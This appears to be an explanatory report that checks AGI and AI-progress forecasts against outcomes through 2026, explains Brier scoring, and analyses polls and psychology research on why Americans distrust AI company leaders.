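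In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of questions, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. The scenario also described the single most likely path, not their average expectation. Lifland's own median date for AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2030, so he had expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

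Their later forecasts instead underestimated AI progress. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028 because AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027* (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, they had all put the chance of such a large effect below 4%.

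Lifland and his colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless someone deliberately slows development. This makes Amodei's forecast of AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by the end of 2027 look much less eccentric. Lifland and his colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of such systems, so they are not making the forecast to promote them. But their forecast depends heavily on METR's rough estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. They also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

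### Nearly everyone was wrong about mathematics

The largest forecasting mistake of the period came mostly from people with no company to promote. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a great unsolved mathematical problem was about 2054.

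The survey question gave as an example the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

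Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think success in 2026 was possible. A researcher who saw a 50% chance of success within 30 years, with the same chance every year, would have given about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. But LEAP's experts were also surprised. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and a quarter of them put it below 30%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

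AI researchers do not always underestimate how fast the field will advance. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a similar survey from 2016 against 32 milestones and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of world-class AI mathematicians was one of the few to anticipate this progress. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus was badly wrong, since calling a forecast fantasy implies that it is off by much more than a few months.

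Sceptical verdicts on AI's mathematical ability went out of date quickly in 2026. In February, a group of mathematicians gave AI a week to solve ten problems in a challenge called First Proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI's answers to a set of ten problems, and that four AI systems between them passed on seven. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of their own predictions for the year, records that by late summer several systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checkable proofs or counterexamples.

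Howlett's conclusion may still be correct, because mathematicians choose problems, teach and explain as well as prove things. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong because it missed a similar distinction between one task and the whole job. But a reader in February would probably have concluded that AI was years away from solving famous problems, and AI seems to have solved one within seven months.

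### Marcus's bets and tests

Marcus's forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as the executives', and on some questions he does better. He was right to doubt that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he has been willing to bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his view of AI's future. A bet is much easier to check than a speech because it requires agreed terms and a date.

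In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out a bet they made with each other. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

Because the odds are ten to one, Brundage's side of the bet makes financial sense only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of passing, and Marcus's side makes sense at any lower estimate. Even a person who was 85% sure that AI would pass should have wanted Marcus's side. If Marcus wins, it will show that Brundage was probably overconfident, but it will not be much evidence for Marcus's own view of AI. In January 2025, a small group of forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus'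 *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

The forecasters thought that tests Marcus had proposed earlier would be much easier for AI, and gave a 96% chance that it would pass more than two of them before 2030. They were 99% sure it would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and 90% sure it could turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI's computer-checked proofs in 2026 suggest that it is close to being able to convert proofs this way, though "any proof" is a very demanding standard.

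Some of Marcus's other claims are as hard to refute as the executives'. Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, a list of his columns, includes a February 2025 headline saying that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". That was true, since nobody had AGI. He could still defend the claim if AGI arrived next year, because companies now do much more than build larger models, and he could credit the other methods. Another headline, from April 2026, refers to nine reasons why AI will not take the reader's job "(yet)". The "yet" makes this claim hard to refute, as "could" does for Amodei's.

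### How the deadline decides who looks better

When forecasters give probabilities, the Brier score is a simple way to compare them. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the square of the difference:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

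A lower score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 1. Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe.

Suppose forecaster A thinks some AI milestone will come very soon, forecaster B is sceptical, and the milestone arrives in the middle of 2026. Each has given the chance that it will have arrived by the end of each year:

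| Deadline | Had it happened? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.04 |
| End of 2026 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.49 |
| End of 2027 | Yes | 97% | 0.0009 | 40% | 0.36 |

Someone who checks only the 2025 deadline will think A is a terrible forecaster, and someone who checks only 2026 will think B is. Over those two years B has the better average score, 0.27 against 0.41, though both did worse than a person who said 50% each time. Adding 2027 puts A ahead, 0.27 against 0.30, even though nothing new has happened. A more careful check would also measure how far each forecaster's expected date was from the middle of 2026.

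The three failed executive forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger all had deadlines in 2025. Amodei's would have been correct with a deadline in early 2026, at least for Anthropic's own code. Todd wrote in October 2026, just after AI's greatest successes in mathematics, when optimists looked unusually accurate. The dates weren't necessarily chosen to get a particular answer, but a reader who saw only one of the two assessments would misjudge how clear the result is.

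AI Digest's respondents also look less accurate by Brier score than they do from their test-score forecasts. Besides the 30% chance for weapons risks, they gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for AI acting by itself. All three happened. The scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.12, which average 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. Three related questions are far too few to judge the respondents' forecasting ability.

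Most executives give no probabilities to score, but Amodei has put his confidence in AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners at 70–80%. At 75%, the middle of his range, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06 if such AI exists by March 2029, the latest of his dates, and 0.56 if it doesn't.

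## What polls show about trust in AI leaders

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of American adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Another 24% said they had some or a lot, including 3% who had a lot.

The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have lowered trust. But opinions of AI itself had barely changed. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

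### Nine executives by name

Quinnipiac asked about leaders as a group. In August 2026, CNBC and the Generation Lab, a research company, asked about nine people by name. They surveyed 1,088 people, according to Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, all of them Americans aged 18 to 34. The question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", as Wilkins reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026), and the answers were "trust" and "don't trust". A majority distrusted every one of the nine:

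| Executive | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 26–29% | 71–74% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26% | 74% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | 76% |
| Peter Thiel, Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | 19% | 81% |

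News reports give different figures for distrust of Altman. TechSpot puts trust in him at 31%, which matches the 69% distrust that Wilkins gives, but Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust at "about 75%". Gizmodo rounded most of its figures to the nearest five, which would turn 69% into 70%, not 75%, so 69% is more likely to be right. That figure makes Altman the second most trusted person on the list, whereas 75% would put him about level with Amodei.

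The highest distrust figures, for Thiel and Karp, have little to do with AGI. The two men run Palantir, which supplies software to the Pentagon and immigration authorities and is not a frontier developer. The poll included four of the five men who do most of the public speaking for frontier developers, omitting Demis Hassabis, and distrust of those four ranged from 69% to 76%. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg means little.

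Amodei's low score is probably misleading, because many respondents may not have known who he was. The CNBC poll seems to have had no "don't know" option, since each leader's two figures add up to 100%. Respondents who had never heard of Amodei therefore had to choose, and most people will not say they trust a stranger. The polling company Morning Consult does offer a "don't know / no opinion" option when it asks American adults whether they trust various AI brands. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that 73% had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April 2026, compared with 44% for OpenAI. Among those with an opinion, about 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI.

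Suppose 30% of respondents knew who Amodei was, and half of those trusted him. If one in eight of the respondents who didn't know him also picked "trust", 24% of the whole sample would have picked it, as in the poll. He would look like one of the least trusted men in the industry even though opinion among people who knew him was evenly divided.

Company reputations also give reason to doubt that Amodei is less trusted than Altman. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of America's most visible brands published in May (Axios, 2026). But a chief executive can be less popular than his company, and neither of these surveys was limited to young adults, so it is unclear which of the two men young people would trust more if they knew both.

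Unfamiliarity can also distort comparisons between groups. Researchers at Caltech found that men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic and xAI. A yes-or-no poll could therefore seem to show that women distrust Amodei more than men do, when the main difference was that fewer women had heard of his company.

Musk and Zuckerberg are too famous for this to explain their results. In February 2025, before most of the disputed forecasts had come due, 54% of all American adults viewed Musk unfavourably and two-thirds viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, according to Sakla's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). An unfavourable view is not quite the same as distrust, but the two are likely to go together.

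### Leaders, companies and AI itself

Several of the best-known AI poll questions are about something other than AI company leaders, though commentators sometimes treat any low number as a verdict on those leaders. For example, Gallup and Bentley University ask, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (wording from Bentley's *Business in Society Report 2026*). "Businesses" includes banks and supermarkets that use chatbots. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% said they trusted businesses some or a lot.

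Other polls ask about the technology. YouGov (2026) found that in February 2026, 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35% trusted it more. A person might distrust AI because chatbots make mistakes, without having any opinion of Altman.

Pew Research Center asks about "technology company leaders", a wider group that includes people who don't sell AI models. In November 2026, 33% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in them to act in the public's best interest, as Ludwig reports in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). These polls and Morning Consult's give the following results:

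| Subject of the question | Poll | Trust | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 24% | 74% |
| Technology company leaders | Pew, November 2026 | 33% | 67% |
| Businesses' use of AI | Gallup, 2026 | 27% | about 73% |
| AI itself | Morning Consult, May 2026 | 37% | 63% |
| AI itself | YouGov, February 2026 | 35% | 58% |
| AI brands, on average | Morning Consult, March and April 2026 | 25% | 17% |

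The last row differs sharply from the others. More people trusted the average AI brand than distrusted it, because 58% had no opinion. Only 2% gave none of the four answers to Quinnipiac's question about leaders. People could answer that question without recognising any executive, based on their views of AI, big companies or billionaires. Many of the 74% may therefore distrust such people in general without distrusting anyone in particular.

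In May 2026 Morning Consult also showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with, so respondents did not have to take a side on the companies' leaders. Only 12% agreed that the leaders were "generally credible and trustworthy", the lowest share for any of the 16 positive statements. But only 28% agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy", so at least 60% chose neither statement.

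Quinnipiac's 74% and Morning Consult's 28% can both be accurate. Many people will say they have little trust in AI leaders when asked directly, but far fewer will pick untrustworthy leaders from a long list of complaints. The finding that very few people strongly trust AI leaders is more solid, because it held in all of these polls.

AI companies also did slightly better than some other institutions when Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. Respondents who distrusted AI companies outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points, compared with 18 points for large technology companies and 28 for the federal government. The only people whom more respondents trusted than distrusted were themselves, their families and their friends.

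### How AI leaders compare with other executives

Americans had little confidence in business leaders before anyone was promising AGI by 2027. In 2016, 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in them to act in the public's best interests, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026). That share rose to 48% in April 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, and fell to 36% by October 2025. It was below half every year Pew asked.

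In the November 2026 survey, Pew randomly assigned respondents to be asked about either business leaders or technology leaders. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 38% had confidence in business leaders and 33% in technology leaders. The technology group had 1,754 people and a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. If the other group's margin is similar, chance is unlikely to explain the five-point difference. The difference is modest, though, and most people who lack confidence in technology leaders would probably also lack it in other business leaders.

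Ludwig writes that confidence in technology leaders was lower than in the other groups Pew asked about. However, the reported figure for elected officials, who might be expected to hold AI executives accountable, was 32%, effectively tied with technology leaders. Journalists got 52%, religious leaders 56% and the military 75%.

Americans had doubts about technology leaders before ChatGPT appeared. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, 55% said these leaders admitted mistakes and took responsibility for them only a little of the time or never. About half said the leaders seldom or never cared about people. Today's distrust of AI executives is thus partly a continuation of the opinion people had formed of Facebook and Google.

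AI leaders seem to be less trusted than technology leaders in general. 24% of respondents trusted AI leaders in Quinnipiac's poll, and 33% trusted technology leaders in Pew's. Pew's middle answers are "a fair amount" and "not too much", while Quinnipiac's are "some" and "not so much". The gap might only reflect this difference in wording, but a series of surveys about business leaders suggests that the labels matter little. In late 2023, Research!America's *How much confidence do you have in each of the following* used "some" and "not much", and 51% gave one of the two favourable answers. It went back to Pew's labels a few months later, and the result was again 51%.

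Other parts of the wording may matter more. Research!America asks about confidence in business leaders to act in "your best interest", and found 50% in 2026. Pew asks about the best interests of the public, and found 38%. The two organisations recruit different samples, which may explain some of the gap, but people could also reasonably expect a company to treat them well as customers but harm everyone else. Quinnipiac's and Pew's questions about leaders differ in several such ways, so a nine-point gap between their results is only weak evidence that people single out AI.

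### Two years of improvement, then a reversal

Gallup has asked its question about businesses since 2023. Trust rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good changed more, falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before rising to 39%.

Morning Consult's more frequent surveys suggest that the change began after October 2025. They measure net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Average net trust across ten AI brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Over the year to April, Google's Gemini gained 6 points and Anthropic gained 1.4, while OpenAI lost 2.2 and xAI lost 5.5.

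Opinion of the technology fell faster. In Laughlin's figures, the share of adults who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. A longer Pew series, which Lahiri cites, measures worry rather than trust. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%. This doesn't contradict the improvement Gallup found, because much of the increase could have happened before Gallup began asking in 2023.

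None of these series tracks trust in AI company leaders. They make it likely that the leaders' standing has got worse since late 2025, but a person can lose faith in AI without changing their opinion of Musk. The timing is also weak evidence of a link between the decline and AGI forecasts, because the deadline for Musk's and Altman's forecasts for 2025 was the end of that year, a couple of months after the decline in Morning Consult's series began.

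People used AI more even as they trusted it less. The share of Americans who used chatbots rose from 31% to 49% between May 2024 and April 2026, according to Laughlin. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 51% used AI for research, up from 37%, but only 21% trusted the results. So an executive cannot cite user numbers as proof that the public trusts his company.

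### Party, age and income

Republicans have only recently come to trust AI companies more than Democrats do. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In the 2024 Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was only 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 that gap had grown to 12 points, while Anthropic's was still 1 point.

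The polls disagree about which party's trust has fallen more. In Gallup's survey, Republicans' trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group. Morning Consult found that Republicans' trust in AI brands had held up since the autumn of 2025, while Democrats' had dropped sharply. Independents trusted the brands least. The difference between the polls may be due to Gallup asking about all businesses that use AI and comparing whole years.

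Trust in AI brands varied more by income than by party. In March and April 2026, net trust was 24 points among people earning at least $100,000 a year and 8 among those earning less than $50,000. The party gap was half as large, with net trust at 19 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats.

The least trusting age group depends on whether the question is about companies or the technology. The youngest adults trust companies least. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Net trust in AI brands was 4 points among Generation Z, 18 among millennials and 9 among baby boomers. Distrust of the technology was highest among the oldest adults, with 48% of people aged 65 and over not trusting AI at all, roughly twice the share among millennials.

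This makes the CNBC poll hard to use as evidence about young people in general. People aged 18 to 34 include nearly all adult members of Generation Z, who trust AI companies least, and the youngest millennials, whose generation trusts them most. The combined figures could conceal a large difference between the two groups. CNBC asked nobody over 34, so the poll can't show that young people distrust these executives more than their parents do. Quinnipiac's result for all adults suggests that their parents don't trust the executives much either.

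### Other countries

British opinion is similar to American opinion. Three in five Britons have a negative view of the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). But they think much worse of tobacco and gambling companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Tobacco was also the most distrusted of 198 industries in Morning Consult's American ranking, which counts only people who have heard of the brands. AI was the tenth most distrusted, just ahead of social media.

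People in much of the world are far more trusting of AI than Americans are. Morning Consult compared 28 countries by asking about ChatGPT, the AI brand it tracks in the most places. Net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but only 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the previous year, it had risen in most countries but fallen in the United States, Canada and Australia.

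Net trust in ChatGPT was positive in all 28 countries but low in several rich ones. Sweden and the Netherlands, both at about 10 points, trusted it less than Britain and the United States did, so Laughlin goes too far in concluding that distrust is almost entirely a problem of rich English-speaking countries. Trust is also not falling in every English-speaking country, since it rose by almost 5 points in Britain over the year.

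Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust around the world every year, found that trust in technology companies was about 30 percentage points higher in China than in the United States. The gap was larger for AI companies, according to *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026). Jones attributes China's high scores partly to its tight control of information. People in China may also be less willing to criticise a favoured industry to a stranger. Worldwide, trust in technology companies fell by 3 points, but trust in nearly every other kind of institution also fell, which suggests that AI was not the main cause.

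International surveys provide even less evidence than American ones about trust in individual leaders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey in which 59% of respondents thought the benefits of AI products outweighed their drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. That is good news for people selling AI products, but someone who likes ChatGPT may not know who runs OpenAI.

### What the questions leave out

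These questions mostly concern what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence and integrity. CNBC asked whether executives would "act responsibly", and Pew asked about the public's best interests. In November 2026, YouGov asked a broader question in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), as Quinnipiac had done. None of the four questions mentions forecasts or covers whether the leaders understand their own technology.

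Respondents could therefore choose "don't trust" whether or not they believed the executives' forecasts. The polls are good evidence that Americans distrust AI leaders, but they can't show whether missed predictions of when AGI would arrive are the reason.

A pollster could test fairly cheaply whether a missed forecast affects trust in Musk. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would read that Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and that this did not happen. The other half would read something unrelated. If both halves then trusted Musk equally, the missed forecast would probably matter little to his reputation, at least among people who already had an opinion of him.

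## Why people distrust AI leaders

Most polls measure whether people trust AI leaders, but not why. Missed AGI forecasts are a plausible reason for distrust, since experiments show that people lose faith in a confident speaker after seeing that the speaker was wrong. But participants in those experiments got much clearer evidence of the mistake than the public usually gets when an AGI forecast is wrong. Fear for jobs and an older distrust of big companies fit the poll results better.

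### What a missed forecast should do to trust

Suppose a listener is 60% sure that an executive is a reliable forecaster, and thinks that reliable forecasters are right 70% of the time and unreliable ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 such executives, 18 of the 60 reliable ones and 32 of the 40 unreliable ones would miss a given forecast. Since 18 of the 50 who miss are reliable, one missed forecast should lower the listener's belief that the executive is reliable from 60% to 36%.

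This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result from a reliable speaker ÷ chance of it from an unreliable one)

The listener starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A miss multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, and a correct forecast multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5.

| Executive's record | Belief that he is reliable |
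|---|---|
| No forecasts yet | 60% |
| One miss | 36% |
| Two misses | 17% |
| One miss and one correct forecast | 66% |
| One claim that nothing could prove wrong | 60% |

An executive who makes one failed prediction and one successful one ends up slightly more trusted than before, so a listener who reads only lists of failed predictions will become too distrustful. The last row applies to statements such as "AGI could arrive by 2026". These can't be proved wrong, whether the speaker is reliable or not, so the listener learns nothing from them about whether the executive is reliable.

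How far a missed prediction should lower trust depends on how much more accurate reliable forecasters are than unreliable ones. AGI dates may be so hard to predict that reliable forecasters get them right 25% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. A miss should then lower the listener's belief that the executive is reliable only from 60% to 58%. A listener who starts at 10% also has little trust to lose, and with the original numbers would end up at 4%.

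A second missed forecast can also be weaker evidence than the first. Musk's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 probably came from the same belief about how quickly extra computing power makes AI smarter. If that belief was wrong, both forecasts were likely to fail, and a listener who treats them as separate mistakes counts the same error twice.

### How people react to confident mistakes

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested how confidence and error affect a witness's credibility. According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript with an imaginary witness. When the witness made no visible mistake, students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt.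 When the witness was wrong about what time a thief had left the victim's room, students found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on whether people were justified in believing what they said. On that view, an executive who had good reasons for a predicted date that turned out wrong should lose less trust than one who made the date up.

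Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, used real prizes and repeated mistakes. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, named a ten-pound range for each stranger. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and cautious ones 30%. Some advisers were right about the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. A second experiment, with 377 people, repeated the test and varied how easily people could find out whether the adviser was right. When they found out for free, the results were similar:

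| Adviser | Credibility in the first experiment (higher is better) | Credibility in the second, with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Cautious and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Cautious and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Being right mattered far more than sounding modest, but confident advisers did worse than modest ones when they were wrong. Even so, in the first experiment, people who had watched an adviser fail five times in a row moved their later guesses 54% of the way towards his advice on average, compared with 84% for an accurate adviser.

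Other people in the second experiment never learned whether their adviser was right. They rated confident advisers higher than cautious ones, and moved 93% of the way towards the confident advisers' advice, compared with 60% for the cautious advisers. The quality of the advice made no difference.

A third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when the most they could win per photograph was two. Only 44% ever did. The share was 35% among people with a confident adviser and 53% among those with a cautious one. Confident advisers were again more persuasive, but people did not rate them as significantly more credible. People can therefore follow confident advice without saying they trust the person who gives it.

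Most people are closer to the group in the experiment that had to pay. Checking an AGI forecast requires finding the original wording, remembering the deadline and deciding what counts as AGI, and there is no prize for doing it. The experiment suggests that most people won't do this, and that they are least likely to check the executives who sound most certain.

### When overconfidence goes unpunished

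*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes three studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore from 2013 in which participants gave higher status to people who acted confidently. Even after participants received clear information about how well those people had really performed, they gave the overconfident ones no less status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

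Tenney and Meikle's group thought the difference might come from how people expressed their confidence. The witnesses had put theirs into words, while Kennedy's subjects had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture. In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisers, then learned how both had performed.

Confidence helped people at first, whether they stated it or showed it in their behaviour. After the results came out, participants thought worse of people who had made overconfident statements than of cautious people. But they still preferred people who had only acted confident to cautious people, unless the behaviour was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. The study attributes this to plausible deniability. Someone who spoke loudly but never said he was 95% sure can, if he turns out to be wrong,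 deny that he claimed to be certain.

If this finding applies to AI leaders, Musk's prediction of AI "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025 should have reduced trust in him more than a vague announcement of "the AGI era" could reduce trust in OpenAI. Executives can also show confidence without committing to a date by building an enormous data centre, but the experiments concerned gestures and voices, not construction projects.

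Leaders may hold back from self-serving advice if they expect to need their credibility again. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader knew more than the followers about whether an investment would pay off, and often gained more than the followers when they invested. Leaders sometimes protected their credibility by not advising followers to invest, even when they could have profited from it. That restraint makes sense when followers can soon compare the advice with the results, but it makes less sense for an executive whose company needs money now and whose AGI forecast can't be checked for five years.

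### Warnings that don't come true

AI leaders also warn about unemployment and catastrophe, so research on false alarms is relevant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%, even if most such nights stayed above freezing.

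*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015) describes an experiment with 354 students and a computer aid that recommended when to apply salt for frost. Even when set at the sensible level, the aid gave mostly false alarms, with no frost on 29 of the 45 nights (64%) when it recommended salt. A more cautious aid recommended salt 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Students trusted the more cautious aid less and followed its advice less often, though the effect was only moderate. At the experiment's prices, the 11 extra warnings cost $11,000 and prevented $10,000 in penalties, so the more cautious aid was only slightly worse than the ideal.

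People may also be unfair to someone who warns of an AI disaster. If an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and nothing happens, that hardly shows he was wrong, since he gave that outcome a 90% chance. The public may still remember his warning as a false alarm.

Adding the probability of frost to the advice did more to make students follow it than reducing false alarms did. Executives who put numbers on their forecasts, as Amodei has sometimes done, may therefore keep more trust when they are wrong. But the students got used to what the numbers meant by seeing dozens of forecasts, and the public can't get that kind of practice with AGI.

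### Research on statements about AI

None of these experiments used forecasts about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) came closer. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading realistic passages that described it in human terms to varying degrees. The passages tested wording, and their subject was AI rather than the people who sell it. The researchers noted that detecting effects, "if they exist", might require longer exposure. An experiment on AGI claims would have the same problem, because one paragraph about Musk may do little to change a reputation formed over many years.

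*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) analyses Reddit posts for trust or distrust in AI models and companies, and for the reasons people gave. This is useful because people chose their own reasons. But the people labelling posts had to leave out trust directed at individuals, so a post calling Altman a liar would not count unless it also expressed distrust of OpenAI or ChatGPT.

Researchers have also argued that hype damages trust in science. *Below the Surface* (2026) calls the cumulative effect of "repeated, unfulfilled promises" corrosive. It cites a study of 462 university press releases about biomedical research, in which a third or more exaggerated the findings, the health advice or their relevance to humans, and most of the exaggerations reached the news. The study is good evidence that hype spreads from institutions to readers, but it does not show that readers later noticed the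 exaggeration and trusted scientists less. Hype may also affect trust in AI executives differently, because people expect companies to advertise.

None of this work isolates the effect of AGI claims on trust in the leaders who make them. The other evidence comes mainly from polls, which can show that two opinions rose together or are common in the same groups, but not that one caused the other.

### Fear for jobs

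More people have come to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Amodei made his warning about entry-level office jobs in May 2025, just after the first Quinnipiac poll. But over the same period AI models improved a great deal and several large companies announced that AI was replacing some of their staff, so it's unclear how much of the rise was due to his warning.

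Gallup's survey results by age give some support for a link between job fears and distrust. Among adults under 30, the share who expected fewer jobs rose by 13 points, the most of any group Gallup singled out, and trust in businesses' use of AI fell by 10 points. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so they account for roughly half of the four-point fall in trust overall.

Other comparisons fit less well. Worry among adults aged 45 to 59 also rose by nine points, and 84% of them expected fewer jobs, compared with 75% of those under 30. Yet trust among everybody over 30 can only have fallen by two or three points on average. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which people aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect job losses, at 63%, but the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59%. Young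 people may have more to lose because they are looking for their first jobs and have decades of work ahead.

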